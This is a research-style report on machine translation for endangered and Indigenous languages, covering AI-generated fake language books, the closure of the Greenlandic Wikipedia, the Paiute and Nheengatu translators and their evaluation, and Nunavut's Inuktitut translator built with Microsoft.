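Similar books exist for other languages. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, the Anishinaabemowin coordinator for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, ordered one on Ojibwe verbs by a "Noah Whitecloud". In *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, Becking quotes her as saying that it was "riddled with inaccurate translations" that learners would later have to unlearn. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* cites a December 2024 Montreal Gazette report on Abenaki books on Amazon with wrong translations and words that were not Abenaki.

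AI very likely wrote the Cree and Ojibwe books, though nobody has publicly admitted making them. APTN ran the Cree book's introduction through three AI detectors, and all of them rated it 100% AI-generated, but such tools are unreliable. Arppe found better evidence. He had feared that someone had copied his laboratory's Cree dictionary, but the entries did not appear to come directly from it. He then asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words and got lists that looked much like the books. The lists contradicted each other, giving *pākwāhk* as "to run" in one and "to play" in another, and *mīcisow* as "to eat" among the verbs and "good" among the adjectives. An official who cannot read Cree could look for similar contradictions by asking a chatbot the same question twice, although matching answers would not prove that either was right.

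Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated content but does not ban it. After APTN contacted Amazon, the company removed the Cree adjectives book and several other titles. The Ojibwe series became unavailable and then reappeared under new listings.

The problem continued in March 2026, when CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* warned about AI-generated dictionaries and elders' teachings circulating online. The Cascade's *AI generating fake Indigenous content*, a summary of CBC's reporting, mentions invented words in Halq'eméylem, a language of British Columbia. Michael Sherbert, an AI ethics expert from the Algonquins of Pikwakanagan First Nation, said the flood of such material was drawing attention away from authentic Indigenous content.

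### Machine-written Wikipedia editions

People also spread invented text without seeking profit. Much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia came from contributors who did not speak Greenlandic and used machine translation. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, the pages had bad grammar, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to save the edition, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders.

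On September 12, 2025, a member of Wikimedia's language committee announced that the committee had accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. According to the decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Early machine-made articles came from experimental translators and later ones from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete the nonsense. The committee cited the risk of harm to the language among its reasons. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

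Jacob Judah's MIT Technology Review investigation also examined the Inuktitut edition and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences included machine-translated passages. That does not mean two-thirds of the text was wrong, but a reader still learning Inuktitut could not tell which passages to trust. The committee's decision covered only the Greenlandic edition.

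### How invented text can return as training data

For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the few sizable free collections of text, so developers often train language models on it. A model trained on pages with invented words can learn those words as real and use them in new translations. When people post these translations online, developers may collect them to train the next model.

Some parts of this cycle are well documented. Machine-written text has appeared on Wikipedia and in books. Alvarez and colleagues added GPT-4o's Comanche sentences to their data and put their full dataset and code online, where anyone can collect them. Meta's researchers gathered web pages and PDFs in more than 2,000 languages. But none of these sources traces a particular wrong word from a page into a training set and then into a model's answers. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders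 usually cannot check. The claim that the cycle makes translations worse is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

Machine-generated text in training data is not always harmful. Back-translation improved Meta's results, but it generated only the English side of the sentence pairs, whereas in the Amazon books the Cree is invented.

Small amounts of bad text can matter in a language with little data. The LakotaBERT project had only about 700 lines of parallel text. If someone put a single book with 1,000 invented example sentences online, those sentences would outnumber a collection that size. Automatic filters might miss them, because a program that identifies languages by typical words and letter patterns could easily accept real Cree words in meaningless combinations.

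Speakers can recognize such text, but the Greenlandic edition had one administrator doing this work. Closing the edition stops new pages from appearing there but does not remove the old ones from the copies developers have already downloaded.

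## Small purpose-built translators: Owens Valley Paiute and Nheengatu

General models often invent words to fill gaps in their knowledge of a small language. Two research teams have instead each built a translator for a single language. A team in California wrote grammar rules for Owens Valley Paiute by hand and uses an LLM only to process the English. A team working on Nheengatu, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, further trained an existing translation model on about 13,000 sentence pairs, many of them from Brazil's Constitution.

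### Writing Paiute by rule

Owens Valley Paiute has fewer than ten fluent speakers, according to *Yaduha (LLM-RBMT)*, a description of the California project. Jared Coleman, the computer scientist who leads it, belongs to the Big Pine Paiute Tribe. WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* reports that he found an archive with an old dictionary and recordings of his elders. This material was enough for him to start learning the language, but far too little to train a translation model.

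Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages*, based their approach on how students learn a language. A beginner with a word list and a table of verb endings can translate "I eat" or "you sing" accurately without being fluent. One of their test sentences, "Birds will migrate and return", illustrates the tool's three steps.

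First, an LLM splits the English into simple sentences, each with a subject, a verb, a tense and sometimes an object. It is instructed to leave out adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and indirect objects. Here it produced "A bird will migrate" and "The bird will return", so the text had already changed from several birds to one at this step.

Next, an ordinary program, rather than the LLM, writes all the Paiute by looking up each word and adding the endings that the grammar rules require. The word for "bird" is *tsiipa*, the ending *-uu* marks a subject that is far from the speaker, and *-wei* means "will". The dictionary had no word for "migrate", so the program kept the English word in brackets and wrote *[migrate]-wei tsiipa-uu*. It did the same with "return".

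Finally, the program lists the parts of the finished sentence in English, and the LLM turns the list into ordinary English for the user: "That bird will migrate. That bird will return." In an example from Loyola Marymount University's *Revitalizing Critically Endangered Languages via Large Language Models*, the tool is asked to translate "The dog is running and jumping". It could reply "I can't translate that exactly, but I can say", followed by two short sentences in English and Paiute.

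This round trip is more dependable than the Weather Service's because the English comes from the program's record of what it wrote, while the Weather Service needs a second model that can read the translation. When Coleman and colleagues had the program build 100 random sentences, the LLM put 98 of them into correct English, including "That house sneezed".

The back-translation check relies on the same dictionary as the translation, so if the entry for "dog" had the wrong Paiute word, the English would still say "dog". In the university's example, the word for "jumping" is *yotsi-ti*, while the team's published vocabulary gives *yotsi* as "fly". One word may cover both meanings, or the example may be a little imprecise, and an English reader could not tell which from the back-translation.

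### What the simple patterns leave out

The first step can lose much of a message. For example, "My brother and I went hiking" became "My brother went. I went." The user can see this result and could rephrase the sentence, but only if they notice that the hiking is missing.

Other differences come from the language itself. Paiute pronouns do not mark gender, so "She is cooking" was translated back as "He is cooking" although the Paiute was correct. The ending *-ti* can mean either "is doing" or "was doing". That difference would matter in a message about a road closure, and the tool cannot add "now" or "yesterday".

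The published vocabulary has only about 70 nouns and verbs, including "drink" and "water", and has no word for "not", no numbers and no days of the week. If an official enters "Do not drink the water", the LLM might drop "not", because it is instructed to leave out adverbs, and pass on "You drink the water". The back-translation would at least show the official that "not" was missing. The tool could not produce the right warning until someone who knows the grammar added rules for negation and commands.

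Coleman and colleagues designed the Owens Valley Paiute translator for learners, not for official messages. A translated sentence with a bracketed English word can still show learners how the language puts a sentence together.

### Five methods on 150 English sentences

*Comparing LLM-Based Translation Approaches for Extremely Low-Resource Languages* (Coleman, Rosales and colleagues, 2026) tested a rebuilt version of the tool against four other methods, again for Owens Valley Paiute. The test used 150 English sentences, 25 of each of six types, ranging from "subject and verb" to more complex structures. The table gives the average cost and time per sentence with GPT-4o, the larger of the two OpenAI models used.

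| Method | What the LLM does | Cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Simplifies the English; a program writes the Paiute | $0.015 | 9.4 |
| Builder | Picks Paiute words one at a time from a list of permitted choices | $0.581 | 18.9 |
| Instructions | Writes Paiute from a short set of grammar rules and a word list | $0.003 | 1.3 |
| Retrieval | Writes Paiute after searching a dictionary and example sentences | $0.107 | 7.3 |
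| Fine-tuning | Writes Paiute after further training on 393 sentence pairs | $0.001 | 1.3 |

The pipeline gave the best and most consistent results. The builder sometimes handled missing words better because it had access to the dictionary's contents. For "The chef prepared a meal", the pipeline left all three main words untranslated, while the builder used the Paiute words for "cook" and "food" and left only "chef" in English. With GPT-4o, the instructions method did fairly well, but its quality varied much more. Retrieval and fine-tuning were consistently worse, with fine-tuning last.

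The scores measure how close in meaning the English back-translation is to the original sentence. A program converts both sentences into lists of numbers and compares the lists. Identical sentences score 1. Unrelated sentences still score well above 0, so the team compared all 11,175 possible pairs of its test sentences and found an average of 0.569, with a standard deviation of 0.059. It treats a score above 0.746, three standard deviations above that average, as very unlikely for unrelated sentences.

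A translation can easily pass that threshold with part of the message missing. The sentence that left out the hiking scored 0.837. In the 2024 test, which used the same kind of score, the correct translation of "She is cooking" scored 0.836.

Because native speakers are rare, intermediate-level speakers judged whether each sentence was grammatical. Any ungrammatical sentence scored 0, even if a reader might have understood it. Retrieval often produced ungrammatical sentences. For "Romeo wrote a letter", it produced *Romeo i-dü-mui-pü piponibü*, which combines something like "has written me" with the word for "paper".

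The rule is reasonable for a teaching tool, since learners might pick up the mistake, but it favors the two rule-based methods. Coleman and colleagues count those methods' output as grammatical by design, so it can never score 0. A scale that gave partial credit would probably have narrowed the gap. The paper presents the five methods' scores in bar charts, without a table of averages, so the exact size of the gap is hard to determine.

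Bracketed words also inflate the pipeline's scores. "The king wore a crown" became *[crown]-neika [king]-uu ma-[wear]-ku*, in which every main word is still English, yet the back-translation scored 0.995. The team therefore scored each sentence again with the untranslated words blanked out, and this sentence's score fell to 0.541, below the average for unrelated sentences.

Yaduha's *Project Status*, a later page from the same project, reports overall scores on COMET, the neural metric that the Weather Service also uses. With GPT-4o mini, the pipeline scored 0.865 on 150 sentences of the same six types, and 0.461 when the untranslated words were blanked out. In the 2026 paper, unrelated sentences averaged 0.452. The pipeline's two scores are not strictly comparable, because COMET may handle blanked sentences badly. But much of the meaning behind the higher score clearly came from English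 words the tool had not translated.

### What the Paiute comparison can and cannot settle

Fine-tuning had little chance of improving on the rule-based tool in this test, because the 393 training pairs came from that tool and could teach the model at most what the rules already covered. The paper also gives *kamü-ii tüka-wei [bread]-neika* as the correct translation of "The jackrabbit is eating the bread", although its own vocabulary lists *-wei* as "will". This may be an error in the write-up that does not appear in the training data.

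The project has since used fine-tuning more successfully. Yaduha reports training a small open model to do only the first step, turning English into the simple patterns, on about 4,400 machine-made examples. Generating the examples cost about 40 cents, and training took about an hour on one graphics card. With untranslated words blanked out, the model scored 0.492, slightly better than GPT-4o mini, though its ordinary round-trip score of 0.792 was lower than GPT-4o mini's. It can run on a local computer, so no Paiute text has to go to a company.

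Retrieval may also work better with more text to draw on. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (2026) describes a system for Dhao, a language of Indonesia, in which a model trained on the New Testament drafts a translation and an LLM corrects it using related sentences and dictionary entries. The LLM is instructed to change the draft only where necessary. Owens Valley Paiute has no comparable body of translated text.

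GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models are now available. The instructions method would probably gain the most from a newer model because it relies most on the LLM's ability to follow grammar rules. It is also the easiest method to set up.

The pipeline's main cost is expert labor. The paper mentions only a "greater implementation cost", without giving hours or a budget. Someone has to know the grammar well enough to write every rule, and someone has to turn the rules into code. Coleman could do much of both after ten years of studying the language, and WHYY reports that he also brought in native speakers and teachers. An agency that wanted such a tool for Yup'ik would need a person or team with the same rare combination of skills.

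Users could seldom catch a mistake, since most of the 36 community members and affiliates surveyed in *Community Voices on Digital Tools for Owens Valley Paiute* (Coleman, 2025) called themselves beginners in the language. *Yaduha (LLM-RBMT)* acknowledges that the project has not yet worked out how to make sure people understand what the output is before they rely on it.

### Turning Brazil's Constitution into sentence pairs

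Nheengatu has an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 speakers, mostly along the Upper Rio Negro. Jesuit missions spread its ancestor through the Amazon, where it was the common language for about two centuries, until the Portuguese banned it in 1757. Nheengatu has been an official language of the municipality of São Gabriel da Cachoeira since 2002, but it is missing from Google Translate and from Meta's system for 1,600 languages.

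In 2023 Brazil's Supreme Court and National Council of Justice published the 1988 Constitution in Nheengatu, after fifteen Indigenous translators had worked on it for two years. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) used this translation as the core of what they describe as the largest collection of parallel text in the language.

Both versions of the Constitution number every article, paragraph, item and sub-item, so the team could match passages by number. This is more reliable than the usual method of comparing sentences by length or meaning. The team's program checks that the numbers in each version follow in order, then pairs passages whose numbers match at every level. Anyone can check a pair by looking up its numbers in both versions.

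This produced 2,496 pairs, of which the team kept 2,482. It also exposed mistakes in the printed translation, including mislabeled items and a missing block of constitutional amendments. The team repaired the numbering and excluded six pairs with wrong content from the test data.

The rest of the collection comes from dictionary examples, school books, teaching materials, grammatically annotated sentences and transcribed conversations. Altogether the team trained on 13,025 Portuguese–Nheengatu pairs, plus 925 French–Nheengatu pairs from a translation of *Le Petit Prince*. The Constitution supplied about 16% of the Portuguese pairs but 35% of their Nheengatu words. Only 23 pairs contain religious text, which is very unusual for a language this small.

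### The Nheengatu model and its scores

Carraro and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's NLLB-200. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new data, so that it keeps most of what it has learned from other languages. NLLB-200 does not cover Nheengatu, so the team added a new language code and gave it the starting values of Guarani, a related language. Training took under 80 minutes on one specialized chip for a model with 600 million parameters and about four hours for one with 1.3 billion.

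The team kept whole articles of the Constitution out of training, so the legal test covers passages the model was not trained on. The table shows chrF++ scores for the larger model, after the team averaged two versions from late in its training. The last column shows the score for copying the Portuguese unchanged.

| Test text | Into Nheengatu | Into Portuguese | Copying the Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
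| Unseen articles of the Constitution | 32.8 | 38.1 | 13.8 |
| Sentences like those in the dictionaries | 64.5 | 58.8 | 12.2 |
| Conversation | 47.5 | 49.4 | 9.3 |

The dictionary score is slightly inflated because 23 of the 371 test sentences share eight consecutive words with the training text. This overlap occurs because several sources include the same traditional stories. Without those sentences, the score into Nheengatu is 62.1.

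Even so, the same model's scores range from about 33 to 62 or more across different kinds of Nheengatu text, so a single score would mean little. Legal text, the closest to an official message, scores worst, well below the 45 that Bansal and colleagues treat as usable. Carraro and colleagues decline to call any score usable. No speaker has yet judged the output, although the team has prepared a questionnaire that mixes machine translations with human ones without identifying which is which.

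### Why legal text is a limited teacher

The Constitution is far better training material than a Bible for most official purposes because it is modern, long and translated by speakers. But more training or doubling the model's size did not improve its translation into Nheengatu of articles it had not been trained on. Carraro and colleagues attribute part of the problem to legal terms such as "civil registry" and "death certificate".

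The model missed 60 different glossary terms in a sample of 40 outputs. Most of these terms were not especially rare, and half appeared about ten times or more in training. They are difficult because the written sources use competing words and spellings for the same thing. The plural of *istadu*, from the Portuguese for "state", appears in the Constitution as *istadu-ita* 63 times and as *istadu-itá* 23 times. The sources use at least four orthographies. The largest modern dictionary had a usable entry for only one of 54 terms that the model still got wrong.

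Training on legal text also did little to prepare the model for ordinary speech. A version trained without conversation scored 23 on conversational text. After the team added 3,408 pairs, about a third of them transcribed conversation, that score rose to 47, while the score on legal text hardly changed. An aid notice has features of both, since it needs exact legal terms but also addresses the reader as "you" and includes instructions on where to go and when.

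The official Nheengatu translation also has errors. It has "65" where the Portuguese has "sixty", and "morning or afternoon" where the Portuguese has "two rounds". In at least three of 20 legal passages the team inspected, the model was more faithful to the Portuguese than the human translation was, but such differences are penalized in automatic scoring.

### Forcing the model to use the right term

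The team compiled a glossary of 904 terms and tried two ways of using it. In the gentler one, the program inserts the Nheengatu term next to the Portuguese word as a hint. On the legal test, these hints raised the share of terms the model got right from 47.8% to 57.3%, while chrF++ fell by about half a point. The averaged model in the table above has the higher chrF++ but got only 44.4% of terms right without hints, so a public body choosing between the two by chrF++ would have picked the one that was worse at legal terms.

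The stricter method forces the model to include the term. On another set of legal passages, forcing raised the share of terms that appeared from 63% with hints alone to 83%. But up to 8.2% of outputs got stuck repeating themselves, sometimes adding list items that were not in the source, compared with under 2% without forcing.

chrF++ hardly registers these loops, and the formula explains why. If a program writes the correct translation three times in a row, it includes everything in the reference, so recall is 1, while precision is about one third. With β = 2, the score is

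100 × 5 × (1/3) × 1 / (4 × 1/3 + 1) ≈ 71

A notice that repeats itself three times would thus score far above the model's usual 33 on legal text. The team added a check for loops and had the model translate any looping sentence again without forcing. This cut loops to 0.9%, but the share of terms fell back to 77%.

The researchers compiled the glossary from written sources, and it has no official standing. They wrote to the Nheengatu language academy but received no reply, which they do not count as approval. They describe the system as an aid to reading and writing, "never official translation".

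### Why similar training gives different results

A few thousand sentence pairs may not be enough for a decent translator in every small language, despite the Nheengatu scores. Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025) tested this in *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* by fine-tuning the same NLLB model on Nheengatu and on Guarani Mbya, a related language. The chrF scores for the two languages differed by about 26 points.

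| Language and training pairs | From Portuguese | Into Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Guarani Mbya, 3,319 | 43.4 | 40.2 |
| Nheengatu, 6,699 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| Nheengatu, cut to 3,319 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Nheengatu, cut to 1,000 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| Nheengatu, cut to 500 | 48.2 | 41.4 |

The amount of data explains only part of the difference. The Nheengatu model scored higher with 500 pairs than the Guarani Mbya model with 3,319. Using a model five times larger did not close the gap, which appeared in both translation directions. Before fine-tuning, the model was similarly bad at both languages.

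Gonçalves and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning worked better for Nheengatu than for Guarani Mbya because of the languages' structure. Nheengatu lost some of its grammatical complexity through long contact with Portuguese and shares its basic order of subject, verb and object. Guarani Mbya has more complex word forms and a more variable word order. If they are right, fine-tuning would probably work even less well for polysynthetic languages such as Yup'ik, which differ even more from the major languages in a model's training data.

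The gap between the Nheengatu and Guarani Mbya scores may have another explanation. The Nheengatu test sentences averaged under five words, while the Guarani Mbya ones averaged six and a half, and short sentences may be easier to translate. Both test sets also came from the same sources as the training text, so near-copies could have raised one score more than the other. Carraro and colleagues found a gap of about 30 points between two kinds of text in Nheengatu alone, which is larger than the gap between the languages. Gonçalves and colleagues also relied on automatic scores. A public body planning a translator therefore cannot predict its quality from the number of sentence pairs, and would have to test it on the kind of notice it issues.

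### When the right word is missing

When a notice includes a term the Paiute tool cannot translate, the tool leaves the English word in brackets, because its program can check whether a word is in the dictionary. An official can see the gap and ask a speaker to fill it. The fine-tuned model always writes a complete sentence. If it has no reliable word for "death certificate", it substitutes something else or leaves the term out, and the sentence looks as complete as any other.

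The fine-tuned Nheengatu model can attempt almost any sentence, so an official could paste in a whole aid notice and get a draft. A Nheengatu speaker might correct that draft faster than translating from scratch, though nobody has measured this. The Paiute tool would reduce the same notice to short statements full of English and drop the address of the office. It puts brackets around missing words but doesn't mark meaning that the LLM drops in the first step, so the user has to spot that loss in the back-translation.

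A developer could add a simple warning to the fine-tuned model by flagging words that never appeared in its training data. In the legal test, 8.7% of the main Nheengatu words had never appeared there. But the warning would not catch most of the errors with legal terms, since only eight of the 60 terms the model missed had appeared twice or less in training.

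## Inuktitut in Nunavut: a government and Microsoft build a translator

Nunavut, Canada's largest and northernmost territory, had far more translated text than the Paiute and Nheengatu teams. Its government publishes documents in Inuktut, English and French, and since 2020 it has been working with Microsoft to build a public translator from those documents. About 37,000 people live in the territory, and 85% of them are Inuit, according to Microsoft's account of the project (2022).

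Inuktut is the collective name for the Inuit languages of Nunavut. Most communities speak Inuktitut, and a few in the west speak Inuinnaqtun. Microsoft (2021) put the number of Inuktitut speakers in Canada at about 40,000, several times the highest estimate for Lakota. But younger Inuit were less likely to speak it very well in 2022 than in 2017, according to Statistics Canada data cited in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026).

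### A legal duty and too few translators

Nunavut's Official Languages Act took effect in 2013 and gives Inuktut, English and French equal status. According to the *Legislation* page of the Office of the Languages Commissioner of Nunavut, residents have a right to deal with the territorial government, the courts and municipalities in whichever of the three they choose, and public institutions must actively offer this choice. The law therefore requires an Inuktut version of official messages.

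The government's Translation Bureau translates for departments and public agencies, but it has a small staff. According to Microsoft's 2022 account, a team of up to five needed about two months to translate a 300-page document. Five people working on nothing else would each have translated only about a page and a half per working day, so the two months probably include time the document spent waiting in the queue.

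The government's technology staff had built their own online translation service, but it needed extensive updating to work with the systems the government introduced in 2020. The chief information officer therefore asked Microsoft for help, and the company's account manager suggested adding Inuktitut to Microsoft Translator.

### What Microsoft released, and when

| Date | Addition to Microsoft's products |
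|---|---|
| January 2021 | Inuktitut text translation, in syllabic characters |
| February 2022 | Inuinnaqtun, Inuktitut in the Roman alphabet, and an improved Inuktitut model |
| December 2024 | Two synthetic voices, Siqiniq and Taqqiq, that read Inuktitut aloud |

The voices help people who understand Inuktitut but cannot read it well. According to *Inuktitut*, a post on a Microsoft blog (GarfieldHe, 2024), Microsoft built them using 11,300 audio files from the government, about 13 hours in total. The speakers read from the Bible, traditional stories and some contemporary novels.

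A synthetic voice reads whatever text the translator produces, including its mistakes, and someone who only hears the message has no English version to compare it with. Pelletier (2024) reports in *'My name is Taqqiq, I can read text'* that Leah Ayaruaq McKay, who had recorded her voice for the project, turned an English fact sheet on tuberculosis into spoken Inuktitut at the launch in Iqaluit, the capital.

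The Government of Nunavut (2024) expected an Inuinnaqtun voice in 2025. In February 2026 it was still looking for ten people to read Inuktitut or Inuinnaqtun scripts in a sound room, at $75 an hour for up to 65 hours each (Government of Nunavut, *Inuktut document readers needed in Iqaluit*, 2026). The recordings were only for training the model, so the Inuinnaqtun voice was probably unfinished at that point.

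### Training on government documents

The system learned from documents that human translators had already put into Inuktut. Christian Federmann, a Microsoft data scientist, called this collection a "big treasure" in an interview for *Found In Translation* (Miron, 2021). Michele Guignard, a consultant on the project, said the model relies much more on how often groups of words appear in a given context than on grammatical rules.

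Microsoft trained the translator on 20 million words of public documents, according to *Found in translation* (Russell, 2025). That is more than 300 times what the US Weather Service needs to start on a new language. It is unclear whether the figure counts English, Inuktitut or both, which matters because an Inuktitut text has far fewer words than its English original.

Government text is also repetitive, which helps a system like this. Departments issue similar forms and reports every year, and the Translation Bureau keeps a database of past translations for its staff to reuse. A common phrase about housing or school attendance may therefore appear hundreds of times with much the same translation.

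Karri Gillis, the government's technology lead on the project, said in 2022 that the translator was better suited to the formal language of official documents and reports than to conversation. The team planned to add children's books, elders' communications and medical conversations.

Voting notices and aid forms are formal government text, so Gillis's comment is encouraging for official messages. But Microsoft's 2022 account includes no accuracy score to support it, nor do the government's press release and Microsoft's blog post on the 2024 launch. Stéphane Cloutier, the government's retired director of official languages, had doubted that AI could handle Inuktitut but concluded that "it works". He had helped lead the project, so his assessment is not independent.

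Researchers can test the translator independently on the legislature's debates. National Research Council Canada matched the Inuktut and English versions sentence by sentence, and researchers used the result in an international translation competition. But the debates are also formal government text, so a good score on them would be little evidence of how well a system translates a family's letter or a dinner menu.

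### The sentences that scored zero

The government hired Jeela Palluq-Cloutier, a translator and teacher from Igloolik, to check the system's output. Her laptop showed English sentences on one side and the Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun translations on the other, and she rated each translation from 0 to 100. These were translations out of English, the direction needed for official messages.

Russell's article describes several failures:

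| English | What the translation said |
|---|---|
| War in Afghanistan | Pandemic outbreak in Arviat |
| Prime rib | Prime minister |
| Condo | Condom |

The first two scored zero. Arviat is a Nunavut community on Hudson Bay that had a large COVID-19 outbreak in the winter of 2020–21, so government documents from that time probably mentioned the outbreak often and Afghanistan hardly at all. When the English words are rare in its training data, a system can produce a familiar phrase instead. Similarly, "prime" in a government document is nearly always followed by "minister" and almost never by "rib".

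The condo error is more worrying for a public body because it occurred in a passage about housing in Nunavut, an ordinary subject for the government. The word "condom" begins with "condo", and health documents presumably mention condoms more often than housing documents mention condos. A system trained on government text can therefore still fail on a government notice that contains a word rare in that text. The Arviat error would be far more dangerous in an evacuation order, where naming the wrong community could send people toward a fire.

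Published accounts do not include Palluq-Cloutier's average rating, so nobody outside the project can tell how common the zeros were. She was also checking the system during development, and Microsoft may have corrected these errors. Speakers at the 2024 launch described the condo and prime rib mistakes as problems with the initial tool.

A 2021 notice on the Government of Nunavut's *Computer Tools* page said that the translator "learns" as speakers use it and provide input, and Chris Barry, president of Microsoft Canada, told the launch audience much the same in 2024. Speakers' corrections can improve a model if developers add them to the training data. Use alone does not show that "prime minister" was the wrong translation, especially when the user cannot read Inuktitut and accepts it.

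### What translators made of Google's service

In October 2024, Inuktut became the first Indigenous language in Canada on Google Translate. Google worked with Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the national organization that represents Inuit in Canada. The service handles both syllabics and the Roman alphabet.

Two professional translators tried it that month for Williams's *'My name is Jeannie and I am from Inukjuak'*. Suzie Napayok, who runs a translation company, found that it translated having one's hands tied in the legal sense as being physically tied up. She was impressed overall and thought the tool good for single words, but said it "won't work if you need a report translated" and that people should always have the output double-checked.

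Jeannie Nayoumealuk, whose company is in Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec, entered a sentence giving her name and home village. She said any Inuk speaker would understand the result, but it was not in the Nunavik dialect. She uses Google's and Microsoft's tools to look up uncommon words and proofread.

These impressions are based on a few phrases and are more than two years old, and Google may have improved the service a good deal since then. The impressions are still useful because the two women read both languages and had no part in building the tool.

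Dialect is likely to remain a problem longer than vocabulary. Nunavut's language authority, Inuit Uqausinginnik Taiguusiliuqtiit, tests government employees in five dialects: South Baffin, North Baffin, Kivalliq, Inuinnaqtun and Nattilingmiutut. Microsoft's translator offers only Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun. A notice in a neighboring dialect can be understandable but still seem to come from somewhere else, so an elder may doubt that it is meant for their community.

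General chatbots may do worse than either translator. Ali Mehdi, a senior director at Heritage Lab, a Nunavik organization that makes its own Inuktitut tools, told Baker in October 2026 that ChatGPT answers Inuktitut questions in "gibberish". This is weak evidence about current models because Mehdi gave no test results and Heritage Lab has a competing translator.

### Informal use, and a care home

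The government said in a 2024 press release that the tool "does not replace professional interpreters or translators". Barry also said it should "augment" them. The clearest rule for staff is in the Government of Nunavut's 2025 written reply to a legislative committee. It describes employees using Inuktut in Microsoft's products to send emails, read documents and create presentations, and adds that this "can be used for informal communications".

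This leaves formal documents to the Translation Bureau, but the bureau's translators can still start with a machine draft. Miron reported in 2021 that the government wanted to use Microsoft Translator in producing its own translations. It is not publicly known whether the government has done so.

Canada's federal government gives more detailed guidance on when to use its own AI translation tool. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* lists informal emails, invitations to internal meetings and personal notes as suitable. It warns that errors in anything for public release, including web pages and health and safety advisories, can have serious consequences. Nunavut could adopt a similar list, which would guide employees more clearly than the word "informal".

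One case in its own reply to the committee is hard to classify. Embassy West Senior Living, a care home outside the territory, has a contract to look after residents from Nunavut and must serve them in Inuktitut. In July 2025 it had one full-time interpreter, and staff were also using a translator app on their phones, presumably Microsoft's, to scan and translate documents and for "basic communication".

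A conversation between a care worker and a resident is informal, but it may be about medication or pain. One interpreter cannot cover every shift, so the realistic alternative to the app at night may be gestures. The app is probably better than gestures for asking whether someone is thirsty. For a change of dose, the home would still need an interpreter on the phone. According to the reply, an interpreter in Churchill, Manitoba, can help with some remote interpretation.

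Other users have had good experiences. Palluq-Cloutier told Russell that a man in an Iqaluit restaurant said he used Microsoft Translator at work every day, and that a resident of an Ottawa retirement home was thrilled to understand English street signs. When Palluq-Cloutier had a tooth pulled in Quebec, her husband photographed the French aftercare instructions, and the app translated them into Inuktitut that she understood perfectly. Although she is an expert, she could judge only whether the Inuktitut made sense, unless she also compared it with the French.

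### What the legislature and the Languages Commissioner have said

Karliin Aariak, Nunavut's Languages Commissioner, investigates complaints about language rights. In 2021 she welcomed Microsoft Translator and told Miron that accessible tools like it could help people get information in their own language.

Since 2025 the debate in the legislature has been mostly about people and dialects. In February 2025 members pressed P.J. Akeeagok, then premier and languages minister, on translation into Nattilingmiutut, the dialect spoken in Taloyoak and Kugaaruk. Eye on the Arctic's *Revitalization of two Inuktut dialects discussed in Nunavut legislature* quotes him as saying his department could not "commit specifically to hiring someone with a specific dialect". He suggested the communities could apply for grants to provide their own translation. If the government's translators seldom write in Nattilingmiutut,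 a model trained on their work will have had little text to learn it from.

The government's 2025 reply to the committee covers seven recommendations on the Languages Commissioner's work, none of them about machine translation. The government mentions Microsoft's tool in an appendix, in response to an older recommendation that institutions give employees what they need to work in Inuktut. The committee asked about interpreters for patients, staff training and unfilled posts, problems that a government might be tempted to neglect once it has a translation app.

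The appendix also includes a more cautious idea from the Commissioner's office, which recommended in its 2018–2019 report that institutions consider multilingual templates for recurring documents such as statistical tables and reports. The only response listed is from Nunavut Arctic College, which agreed and promised to explore the idea. As with the FCC's emergency alerts, translators could check the templates' wording once, before anyone needed it.

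The government has been changing how it settles new terms. The Translation Bureau sends them to the language authority for review. Under a policy planned for 2025, the Bureau uses its own choice until the authority gives guidance. A term can therefore change after Microsoft has trained its model, and the model will keep producing the old term until someone updates it.

The Legislative Assembly of Nunavut's *Bill 76* (2025), which became law that September, renamed one of the two language laws the Inuktut Protection Act. The government told the committee that the bill would give institutions 90 days to answer the Commissioner's recommendations. Aariak's term as Commissioner had ended in 2025, and the post was vacant at the time of the reply. Aariak returned for another five years on April 8, 2026.

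### Everyday access and public language data

The main argument for the project is that anyone with a phone can now get at least a rough Inuktitut version of an English document without waiting for the Translation Bureau. Hiring more translators could not plausibly put one in every clinic, classroom and street. For someone who reads only Inuktitut, an imperfect translation of a bus sign or an email is usually better than none.

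Russell (2026) reports in *Safe Mode* that some people celebrated the project, but northerners working in AI saw an obvious downside in the government giving a foreign company a collection that took Inuit translators decades to produce. People in the field compare the way large technology companies take Indigenous data without permission to colonialism. Heritage Lab, by contrast, keeps its Inuktitut material in a closed system.

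Unlike the practice these critics describe, the Nunavut project had the permission of an elected government. Mehdi complained to Baker that ChatGPT had used Inuit data without consulting communities, whereas the government of Nunavut, a territory that is 85% Inuit, approached Microsoft and chose what to share. That is a much stronger form of consent than technology companies get for most endangered languages, but it is incomplete, because Inuit in Nunavik and elsewhere also speak Inuktitut and had no vote in Nunavut's decision.

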